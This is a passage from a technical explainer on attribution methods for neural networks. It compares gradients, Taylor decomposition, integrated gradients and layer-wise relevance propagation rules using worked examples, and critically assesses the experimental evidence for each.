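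Simonyan and colleagues then used the maps to locate objects, although they had trained the network only on image labels. They took the object's typical colours from the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and the background's from the 30% with the smallest, then used a segmentation algorithm to outline the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with object locations. Large gradients therefore tend to lie on the object, which is useful, but we can infer little from this about how much of the score each pixel accounts for.

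### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. A common way to turn this into pixel scores is to square the derivatives, $R_i = (\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$. Montavon and colleagues point out in their 2017 tutorial that these scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they decompose the steepness of the function at x rather than its value. Adding 100 to a network's output would change its value for every input but leave the derivatives, and therefore the pixel scores, unchanged.

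One can also read the squared derivatives as a Taylor decomposition with a badly chosen reference point. The 2015 paper takes a tiny step δ from x in the direction in which f falls fastest and expands f there. Pixel p contributes $\delta(\partial f/\partial x_p)^2$. If two pixels have derivatives of 3 and 1 and δ = 0.01, they contribute 0.09 and 0.01, whether the output is 5 or 500. Nearly all of the output stays in the zero-order term, which is not assigned to any pixel.

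Even the direction can mislead. Bach and colleagues observe that following the gradient downhill from x does not necessarily lead to a nearby root, and may end at a local optimum where the classifier still gives the same answer. The gradient can also vanish altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

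which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a sensitivity map would be blank, even though the output is 1 only because the input is no longer 0.

### One neuron, many exact answers

Expanding at a root avoids these problems, but the answer depends on which root one takes. A single ReLU neuron with two inputs is enough to see this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

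At (2, 1) the output is 2. The function is zero on and below the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. The slope is ambiguous on the line, because it is (0, 0) on the side where the neuron is off and (1, 1) on the side where it is on. The first two rows of the table use (1, 1).

| Reference | Slope | Change from reference | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest root, (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
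| root (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| root (0, 0), where the neuron is off | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| gradient times input | (1, 1) | not needed | (2, 1) | 3 |

In each of the first two rows, the contributions add up to the output with no remainder. A root at (a, 1 − a) gives the contributions (2 − a, a), so moving the root along this line can produce any two numbers that sum to 2. For example, the root (−1, 2) gives 3 and −1. If the inputs can't be negative, a must lie between 0 and 1, and the first input receives between 1 and 2. So the absence of a remainder barely constrains how the output is split between the inputs here.

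The last row shows gradient times input, a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input, evaluated at x, and needs no root. Its scores add up to 1 more than the output because it assigns the bias of −1 to neither input.

### A network made of flat pieces

The behaviour of this neuron carries over to whole networks. For a given image, every ReLU in the network is either on, and copies its input, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums with constants added, which is itself one weighted sum plus a constant:

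$$f(x) = w_r^\top x + b_r \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in region } r.$$

A function of this form is called affine. Max-pooling is linear as long as the same neuron has the largest value in each pooling window, because the layer then copies those neurons. Average pooling is linear everywhere. A ReLU network with either kind of pooling is therefore piecewise affine. The borders between its regions lie where a ReLU switches on or off, or where a different neuron becomes the largest in a max-pooling window. The neuron above has two regions. A network with n ReLUs could have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, though many may never occur.

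Within one region the gradient is constant, so a Taylor expansion has no remainder. A root in the same region as x, or on that region's border, therefore gives an exact decomposition. But a large network has many regions, and the one containing x may have no root.

If the network has no biases, gradient times input is exact. Multiplying the image by a positive number t multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by t. Since max(0, tz) = t max(0, z), the activations also grow by the factor t, and so do the maxima and means of the pooling windows. Repeating this argument for every layer gives

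$$f(tx) = t f(x).$$

Now differentiate both sides with respect to t. The chain rule turns the left side into a sum over the inputs, and the right side becomes f(x):

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx) = f(x).$$

Setting t = 1 gives the result wherever the gradient exists. The 2017 tutorial explains the same fact in terms of roots. Scaling x towards zero never flips the sign of a weighted sum, so the path stays in one region and ends at a root, the all-zero input.

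In a network with biases, gradient times input adds up to $f(x) - b_r$, where $b_r$ is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. For example, if h = max(0, x + 1) and f = 3h − 2, then at x = 1 the output is 4, but gradient times input gives 3. The remaining 1 is $b_r = 3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-2)$, which comes from the hidden bias of 1 and the output bias of −2. Reporting the biases as separate parts therefore always makes the decomposition exact, but in a deep network they may account for a large share of the score.

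An exact decomposition still has two other weaknesses. An input of zero always gets a contribution of zero, however strongly the network reacts to it, and the meaning of zero depends on an arbitrary choice of image encoding. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image from their network's inputs, so a zero represents an average pixel rather than a black one.

The other weakness is that the gradient jumps at the border between regions. For max($x_1$, $x_2$), gradient times input is (1.01, 0) at the point (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues gradually moved a handwritten "2" across the input of a convolutional network and added up the contributions in each quarter of the image. The network's score changed relatively little, but the contributions from simple Taylor decomposition varied strongly.

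### The cost of finding the nearest root

Choosing the root nearest to x seems a natural way to settle the matter. Bach and colleagues recommend a close root because it tends to keep the remainder small, and the 2015 paper adds that it should remove the object while changing the image as little as possible. Formally, one has to

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \xi - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0,$$

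with ξ restricted to valid images.

If the function is smooth and the root doesn't have to be a valid image, choosing the nearest root also guarantees that no contribution is negative. The shortest line from x to the surface where f = 0 meets that surface at a right angle, and so does the gradient. The gradient and the change x − x̃ therefore point the same way, so their product at each pixel can't be negative.

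This guarantee has an odd side effect. When a linear model is decomposed at the nearest root, the contributions depend on the input only through the output. The nearest root lies along the weight vector, so each input's contribution is the output multiplied by that input's squared weight and divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the linear model from the beginning, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 3$, the point (3, 2, 4) has an output of 9 and contributions of about 6.86, 1.71 and 0.43. The second input now counts in favour, because it is lower than at the root. More worryingly, the point (0, 0, 12) also has an output of 9 and receives the same three contributions, although its first two inputs are zero.

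In a deep network no formula gives the nearest root, and an iterative search has to evaluate the network and its gradient many times. The problem may not be convex, so the search can end at a root that isn't the nearest. A procedure from Bach and colleagues needs less computation. It takes other images x′ whose scores have the opposite sign to that of x. The score must be zero somewhere on the straight line from x to x′, and repeatedly halving the interval finds that point. Each x′ gives one root, and one can keep the root with the smallest remainder or average the results over several roots.

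Even a successful search may not produce the blurred building. Looking for the smallest change that removes a score is much like looking for an adversarial example, an image with an alteration that people barely notice but that changes the classifier's output. The nearest root of a deep network may well be an image that still shows the building.

The 2015 paper tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. Each 28×56-pixel image contained a distracting digit from 4 to 9, and the network had to output 100 if the other digit was from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. The network summed the outputs of 400 ReLU neurons, with no positive biases. In place of the nearest root, the researchers used the nearest point where the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The heat maps concentrated on the correct digit and were mostly positive, but their totals fell well short of the network's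 output. The paper reports that the method "dissipates a large fraction of the relevance", and shows this in scatter plots without giving a percentage.

The error goes in that direction because this network is a sum of ReLU neurons, which curves only upwards, as every neuron that switches on makes it steeper. Its tangent at any point lies on or below the function, so a first-order expansion can underestimate the output but never overestimate it. For example, if f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2), the output at x = 4 is 3 + 2 = 5. At the nearest root, x = 1, only the first neuron is about to switch on, so the slope on the active side is 1 and the contribution is 3. The remaining 2 comes from the second neuron, which is off at the root and so doesn't appear in the gradient there.

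On a network with a second layer of ReLUs, Taylor decomposition of the whole function gave noisy, incomplete heat maps and again lost relevance. The root search needed too much computation to run on two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. The researchers instead expanded each neuron separately, because a formula can give the root for a single neuron.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

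Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the network whole and removes the remainder in another way. It uses the gradients at all points on the straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to x. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate gives the total change. The contributions therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. If the baseline is a root, they add up to f(x).

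In a ReLU network, the integral averages the slopes of the regions along the line, weighted by how much of the line lies in each region. For the function that levels off at x = 1, the slope is 1 on half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which matches the change in the function's output. For the sum of two ReLUs, the slope is 1 on the first third of the line from x = 1 to x = 4 and 2 on the rest, so the contribution is 3 × 5/3 = 5. This includes the 2 units that the expansion at the root missed.

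In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Since the correct total is known, users can check the sum and add points if it is too far off.

Economists had derived the same formula while working on the wage problem. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, removed the remainder from the 2013 method by averaging each characteristic's effect along the straight line between the two group means. Sundararajan and colleagues trace their version to another branch of economics, where Aumann and Shapley published a rule in 1974 for sharing the cost of a project among its users.

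Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to x, but any other path between them would also give contributions with the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Two inputs are interchangeable if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values at both ends of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, can satisfy the same requirements. For min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because the first input is smaller all along the line, whereas the Shapley value gives (½, ½). They call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

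Later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, replaced those claims with four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. They also showed that the points where ReLU and max functions are not differentiable don't cause problems, because smooth approximations of the network lead to the same contributions. These results strengthen the case for integrated gradients, but only for someone who accepts the conditions and has already chosen a baseline.

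The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of root did. For the ReLU neuron at (2, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives (4/3, 2/3), because the neuron is on for the last two thirds of the line. The baselines (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 1) and (2, 0), the same as the corresponding roots. The baseline (2, 0), where the output is already 1, gives (0, 1), which explains only the output's increase from 1 to 2.

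Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. A low score alone isn't enough, because an adversarial image can also have one, and its peculiarities would show up in the heat map. They note that an image of random noise also contains no object, but that a black baseline may show edges more cleanly. But a black pixel in the photograph equals the baseline, so its contribution in the formula is zero even if the network recognises the object by its black parts. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described choosing a baseline as an open research question, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey still treated the reference as a choice that authors need to report.

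The evidence that the method works on real networks varies in quality. Sundararajan and colleagues judged by eye that its heat maps showed the distinctive features of photographs better than gradient times input did. They had turned to mathematical requirements because they could find no experiment that separated the faults of an explanation from those of the network or of the altered test images. Their most convincing example is a flaw in a network that predicts the activity of molecules, because they could confirm it without relying on the heat map. Several atoms in one molecule received identical contributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute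 equally.

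## Layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backward through the network one layer at a time, whereas Taylor expansion and integrated gradients treat the whole network as one function of the pixels. LRP divides the output value among the neurons of the last hidden layer, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. This takes one backward pass and requires no root point or baseline.

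### Passing relevance back through a layer

Consider a neuron j and the neurons i that feed it. Input i supplies the term $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, the terms and the bias add up to $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, and the neuron's activation is $x_j = g(z_j)$, where g is its nonlinear function. When the backward pass arrives at this neuron, we already know its relevance $R_j$ and have to split it into messages $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, one for each input. Bach and colleagues impose two conditions:

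$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and the messages leaving it add up to the same amount. The relevances in every layer therefore add up to f(x). These conditions define LRP as a family of methods, because they don't determine the size of each message.

The basic rule makes the messages proportional to the terms:

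$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, and the output $h_1 + h_2$. At x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are 1 and 3, and the output is 4. The activations are also the output neuron's terms, so $h_1$ receives a relevance of 1 and $h_2$ a relevance of 3. The terms of $h_1$ are 2 and −1, which add up to its relevance, so they are also its messages. The same holds for $h_2$, whose terms are 2 and 1. The first input therefore receives 2 + 2 = 4 and the second −1 + 1 = 0.

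Gradient times input gives the same answer. Near (2, 1), both hidden neurons are on and the output is $(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$, with gradient (2, 0). The two methods agree in any network made of weighted sums and ReLUs. For a neuron that is on, $x_j = z_j$. If its relevance equals $x_j$ times the derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$, then $R_j/z_j$ is that derivative, and by the chain rule the messages give each input its activation times its derivative. The relevance of the output neuron has this form, so the relevance in every layer below does too. For such networks, any claim that LRP is new has to rest on its other rules.

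The two methods differ for other nonlinearities. The basic rule never uses the slope of g, so a neuron can pass on its relevance even where g is flat or has no derivative. This matters for the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs.

Biases break the conservation of relevance, because the messages of the basic rule add up to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$ rather than $R_j$. For the neuron max(0, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$) at (2, 1), their sum exceeds the output by 1, as it did with gradient times input. Bach and colleagues note that one can spread the difference over the inputs if necessary.

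### Terms that nearly cancel

The basic rule also produces huge messages when $z_j$ is small. Suppose a neuron without a bias has a relevance of 1 and two terms, 10 and −9.9, so that $z_j = 0.1$. The messages are 100 and −99. They correctly sum to 1, but the heat map may show two large opposing values.

The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator $z_j$ away from zero. It adds $\varepsilon$ if $z_j$ is positive or zero and subtracts $\varepsilon$ if $z_j$ is negative. However, some relevance disappears at every neuron, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs all of it.

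The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative terms separately. In the notation of Montavon and colleagues,

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a term, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, each including the bias if it has that sign. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1.

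| Rule | Message for the term 10 | Message for the term −9.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 100 | −99 | 1 |
| epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.5 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The alpha-beta rule keeps the messages small without losing relevance, but it discards the size of the negative terms relative to the positive ones. With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative input would still receive −1 if its term were −0.01 instead of −9.9. The rule also needs an exception for neurons with no negative terms, such as $h_2$ above, because the second fraction would be zero divided by zero.

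### Blank paper as evidence

Bach and colleagues tried the basic rule on networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, so both could contribute to the score. In images of a 4, the gap at the top counted strongly in favour of "4" and against "9", because a stroke across the gap would turn the digit into a 9. Networks with ReLUs and with hyperbolic tangents gave similar heat maps.

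To check the relevance scores, they inverted pixels in 1,011 images of a 3 and 983 of a 4. The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly when they inverted the pixels with the highest relevance first, and slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. They also computed heat maps for the wrong digit. When they inverted the pixels that counted against "8" in images of a 3, the network eventually began to classify the images as an 8.

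These results show that the signs and sizes of the scores carry information about the network. They don't show that LRP is better than gradient times input, because the test applied the basic rule to a ReLU network, where the two methods produce the same heat maps. Bach and colleagues also acknowledge that digits favour their method, since a classifier learns them well and people can easily judge the heat maps.

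### One Taylor expansion per neuron

Bach and colleagues chose their rules because they were plausible and conserved relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed later in 2015, instead derives rules from Taylor expansions. It expands each neuron separately, which avoids many of the problems with expanding the whole network at once. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that one linear expansion can't capture both the local and global effects that a deep network's prediction combines, and that the network's gradient is often noisy. A single ReLU neuron is easier to expand because it outputs a weighted sum, or zero if that sum is negative.

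The method treats the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below. It chooses a root point of that function, $\tilde x^{(j)}$, expands the function there, and adds up the first-order terms over all neurons j:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde x^{(j)}} \big(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)}\big).$$

Each neuron has its own root, so the network as a whole doesn't need a single reference image. If every neuron's expansion is conservative and positive, the final heat map is too.

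Montavon and colleagues begin with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and adds up their activations. The relevance of the output is $\sum_j x_j$. This is zero wherever the activations sum to zero, but a ReLU can't output a negative number, so the only possible root is the point where every activation is zero. All the slopes are 1, and each hidden neuron receives a relevance equal to its activation. We therefore know the relevance as a function of the pixels:

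$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

If the neuron is off, the image is already a root and there is nothing to distribute. If it is on, we start at x and move along some direction v until the weighted sum plus the bias reaches zero. The distance we have to move follows from the equation of the line, and the change in input i is

$$x_i - \tilde x_i = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

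Multiplying by the slope $w_{ij}$ gives the message

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The fractions add up to 1, so the neuron's relevance is conserved exactly. The Taylor expansion has no remainder because the function is linear between x and the root. The only remaining choice is the direction v.

### How the permitted inputs lead to different rules

If the inputs can take any value, the obvious choice is the nearest root, which lies along the weight vector, as it did for the linear model. Setting $v_i = w_{ij}$ gives the w-squared rule:

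$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j.$$

For $h_2$ in the small network, the nearest root to (2, 1) is (0.5, −0.5). If the inputs are outputs of ReLUs, the negative value is impossible.

For non-negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues keep the inputs with negative weights fixed and shrink the others towards zero in proportion. At the end of this path, no positive terms are left and the neuron is off, so the path must contain a root. The direction has $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. The result is the z-plus rule, where $w_{ij}^+ = \max(0, w_{ij})$:

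$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

When the inputs are non-negative and there are no positive biases, this is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The derivation thus gives a reason for parameter values that users had previously chosen by trial and error.

Pixels usually have a lowest value $l_i$ and a highest value $h_i$, with zero between them or at one end. Here the path leads from the image towards an extreme image, in which every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight its highest. With $w_{ij}^- = \min(0, w_{ij})$, this gives the z-B rule, named after the box of permitted values:

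$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the amount by which the weighted sum of neuron j falls when pixel i moves to its value in the extreme image.

The basic rule fits the same scheme, with a path from x straight towards the all-zero input. The table shows all four rules applied to the small network at (2, 1), where $h_1$ and $h_2$ have relevances 1 and 3. For the z-B rule, each input may lie between 0 and 4.

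| Rule | Root for $h_1$ | Root for $h_2$ | Messages from $h_1$ | Messages from $h_2$ | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (4, 0) |
| z-plus | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| z-B | (1.6, 1.6) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, 1) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| w-squared | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |

Every row adds up to 4. The rules differ most in how they treat the second input's negative effect on $h_1$. The basic rule assigns it a negative contribution, the z-plus rule assigns none, and the z-B rule assigns a positive one because the input is 1 but could have been as high as 4. The z-B result is reasonable, but it measures the input against its upper limit, so it would change if that limit were 10. All the rules except the basic one guarantee non-negative contributions, because under them $v_i w_{ij}$ is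 never negative.

Restricting the root to permitted inputs still leaves more than one to choose from. The nearest root for $h_1$ is (1.5, 1.5), which contains no negative values, yet the z-plus rule uses (1, 1). Montavon and colleagues explain that the nearest root within a restricted set can be hard to find, so they search along a single line that is sure to contain a root. The rules are therefore partly a matter of convenience, although a simple formula is very useful when it must be applied to many neurons.

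### Why the biases must not be positive

The neuron max(0, $x_1 + x_2 + 1$) outputs at least 1 for all non-negative inputs, so none of them can serve as a root point for the Taylor expansion. If its bias were zero or negative, the neuron would output zero at (0, 0), giving it a root there. A zero or negative bias also ensures that the search paths for the z-plus and z-B rules reach a root. With a positive bias, a neuron with only negative weights could be active because of its bias alone, and the z-plus rule would have no positive terms to which it could assign the neuron's relevance.

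Negative biases don't cause this problem. For max(0, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$) at (2, 1), the z-plus rule uses the root (2/3, 1/3) and gives contributions of 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to the output of 2. The rule divides the effect of the bias between the inputs in proportion to their terms, 2 and 1.

Montavon and colleagues kept the biases of their own digit networks at or below zero throughout training. Ready-made classifiers can have positive biases, so the researchers treated each one as an extra neuron by adding it to the denominator of the propagation rule. The biases then receive some of the relevance, so the pixels' contributions add up to less than the output.

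### A model for the relevance of deeper neurons

In a deeper network, the relevance of a neuron in a middle layer comes from the layers above it. To expand that relevance, we need to write it as a function of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues propose two such functions, which they call relevance models.

The min-max model is a small network trained to predict the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron:

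$$\hat R_k = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad a_j = \min\Big(0,\; \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big).$$

Here v and d are learned, and l runs over neurons in a higher layer. The bias $a_j$ is never positive, so the rules derived above apply. It also brings in information from the higher layer, because a strongly negative $a_j$ switches off a feature that is present in the image but irrelevant to the current prediction. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and $R_k$, and the heat map is conservative up to the remaining error.

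The other model needs no training. If the layer above uses the z-plus rule, the relevance of neuron k is

$$R_k = x_k\, c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}.$$

If $c_k$ were constant, $R_k$ would be an ordinary ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by $c_k$, and the same rules would apply to it. But $c_k$ contains $x_k$ in its denominator. This makes no difference if the neurons above have only positive weights and no biases, because the activation of neuron $l$ then equals the denominator, and a relevance proportional to that activation is also proportional to the denominator. With negative weights, the activation and the denominator can differ, so $c_k$ can vary with $x_k$. Montavon and colleagues assume that this dependence is weak enough to ignore, which makes the connection to Taylor expansion looser in a deep network than in their one-layer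 example.

Repeating the argument for each lower layer gives the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where the rule depends on the range of pixel values. In a pooling layer, the method divides relevance within each window in proportion to the activations. The procedure is again a single backward pass, with no parameters to set.

### Digits beside a distractor

The first test used the one-layer network described earlier, which detects digits from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. Montavon and colleagues trained it to output fixed values, rather than just to classify, so that all positive examples had about the same amount of relevance to distribute. Pixels ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so inputs could be negative. The researchers compared the w-squared and z-B rules with sensitivity maps and expansion at the nearest root.

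All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit. The sensitivity maps were patchy and marked the empty border of the image. The w-squared rule gave blurred heat maps that did not line up well with the strokes, probably because it does not use the pixel values at each neuron. The z-B maps were also blurred, but covered the whole digit and followed its position.

Plots of total relevance against the output confirmed that both deep Taylor rules conserved relevance, unlike expansion at the nearest root. Neither deep Taylor rule produced negative values. Both properties follow from the formulas, so the plots are mainly a test of the software. The better alignment of the z-B maps is more informative, but it was judged by eye on a few examples.

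The second network had two hidden stages. The first had 400 ReLU neurons and summed their activations in groups of four to give 100 values. The second had another 400 and summed their activations to give the output. Sensitivity maps and expansion of the whole network both failed at this depth, but both versions of deep Taylor decomposition still produced complete maps, similar to those for the shallower network. The trained relevance model was nearly conservative and the training-free one was fully conservative. Their heat maps were of about the same quality, so training an additional model brought no visible benefit for this network.

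### Photographs

Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free method to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two convolutional classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs. They left the networks unchanged and used the z-B rule in the first convolutional layer and the z-plus rule above it. The backward pass skipped the normalisation layers, which rescale activations. They then added the relevances of the three colour channels to get one value per pixel.

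The eight example photographs came from public image collections. The heat maps marked the dorsal fin of a shark, the head of a cat, the flame above some matches and the wheels of a motorcycle. Where a picture contained two frogs or two stupas, they marked both. A wood pattern behind the matches received little relevance. The method did less well on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where a significant amount of relevance fell on the background. Sensitivity maps of the same photographs concentrated on a few scattered pixels.

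This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers judged only eight pictures, by eye, and didn't measure how removing the marked pixels would change the score. A heat map that outlines the object looks right to a person even if the network uses only part of the object. Montavon and colleagues attribute the relevance lost on the sheep and the scooter to confusion in both the network and the heat-mapping procedure, but the pictures can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also consider GoogleNet's maps better than CaffeNet's because GoogleNet is the more accurate classifier, which may be true, but they don't test it.

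In a close-up of a volcano, the heat maps showed a grid artefact. Its spacing matched the steps in which the first filter moves across the image, which are four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet.

The supplement to the paper compares deep Taylor decomposition with the older epsilon and alpha-beta rules. Deep Taylor maps looked similar across all the networks, whereas the best parameters for the older rules varied. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the alpha-beta rule worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. But the older rules gave sharper pictures with less of the grid artefact, and they assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues did not know why and left the question to future work.

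### Different rules for different layers

Deep Taylor decomposition uses one rule for pixels and another for hidden layers. Later work mixes rules more freely. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) explain the image classifier VGG16 using a flat rule (which shares relevance evenly) at the input, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule everywhere else.

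Another common choice, the gamma rule from 2019, replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ in the basic rule with $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and on non-negative inputs it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. In the small network, γ = 1 gives contributions of about 3.33 and 0.67, between the (4, 0) of the basic rule and the (3, 1) of the z-plus rule. Changing γ adjusts how much negative evidence counts in each layer, but having to choose it brings back the tuning that deep Taylor decomposition had avoided.

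Newer architectures also multiply activations together, so there is no sum to supply the proportions. Some recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, multiply a signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Xiong and colleagues describe a rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. AttnLRP, a 2024 method for transformers (the architecture of current language models), divides the relevance of one such product equally between its two factors. Both rules conserve relevance, but they differ because a product has no natural split, even when relevance is propagated layer by layer.

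### Rules for operations instead of layers

Separate rules for each kind of layer are inconvenient because new kinds keep appearing. AttnLRP's software, for instance, requires a modified copy of every model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this by defining rules for basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. Their method, DynamicLRP, follows the same graph backwards but passes relevance along it instead of gradients.

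The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, using a placeholder called a promise, and continues down the graph until it reaches an operation that has stored usable values. It then recomputes a and b from these values, divides the relevance and sends the shares down the path it has already covered. The running time stays within a constant factor of a backward pass, though each promise takes up memory.

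For an addition a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. This ignores their signs, much like the rule that Bach and colleagues gave as a cautionary example for linear models. If a = 6 and b = −2, b receives a quarter of the relevance, as though it had increased the sum.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which let it process 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound, with no code specific to any network. This is a major practical advance, but having a rule for nearly every operation doesn't show that the resulting contributions are right.

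Lee and Millan Arias tested this separately by blurring an image's pixels in steps, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measuring the area between the two curves of the network's score. A larger area is better, and a random order gives about zero. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, an established LRP program, scored 1.69. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. To match AttnLRP, they set γ to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for other weighted layers, so the method is automatic only after someone has chosen the parameters. The paper's text and tables are also inconsistent about which image dataset was used with which model, which makes the exact scores harder to rely on.

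### Relevance along paths

An ordinary heat map shows how much relevance reaches each pixel but not which hidden neurons it passed through. The framework of Xiong and colleagues keeps this information by assigning relevance to walks, paths that contain one neuron from each layer. The relevance of a walk is the output neuron's share multiplied by the fraction passed on at each step:

$$R(n_0, \dots, n_L) = R(n_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l),$$

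where $n_l$ is the neuron in layer l and $R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)$ is the fraction of its relevance that goes to $n_{l-1}$. The fractions leaving each neuron add up to 1, and so do the relevances of all walks.

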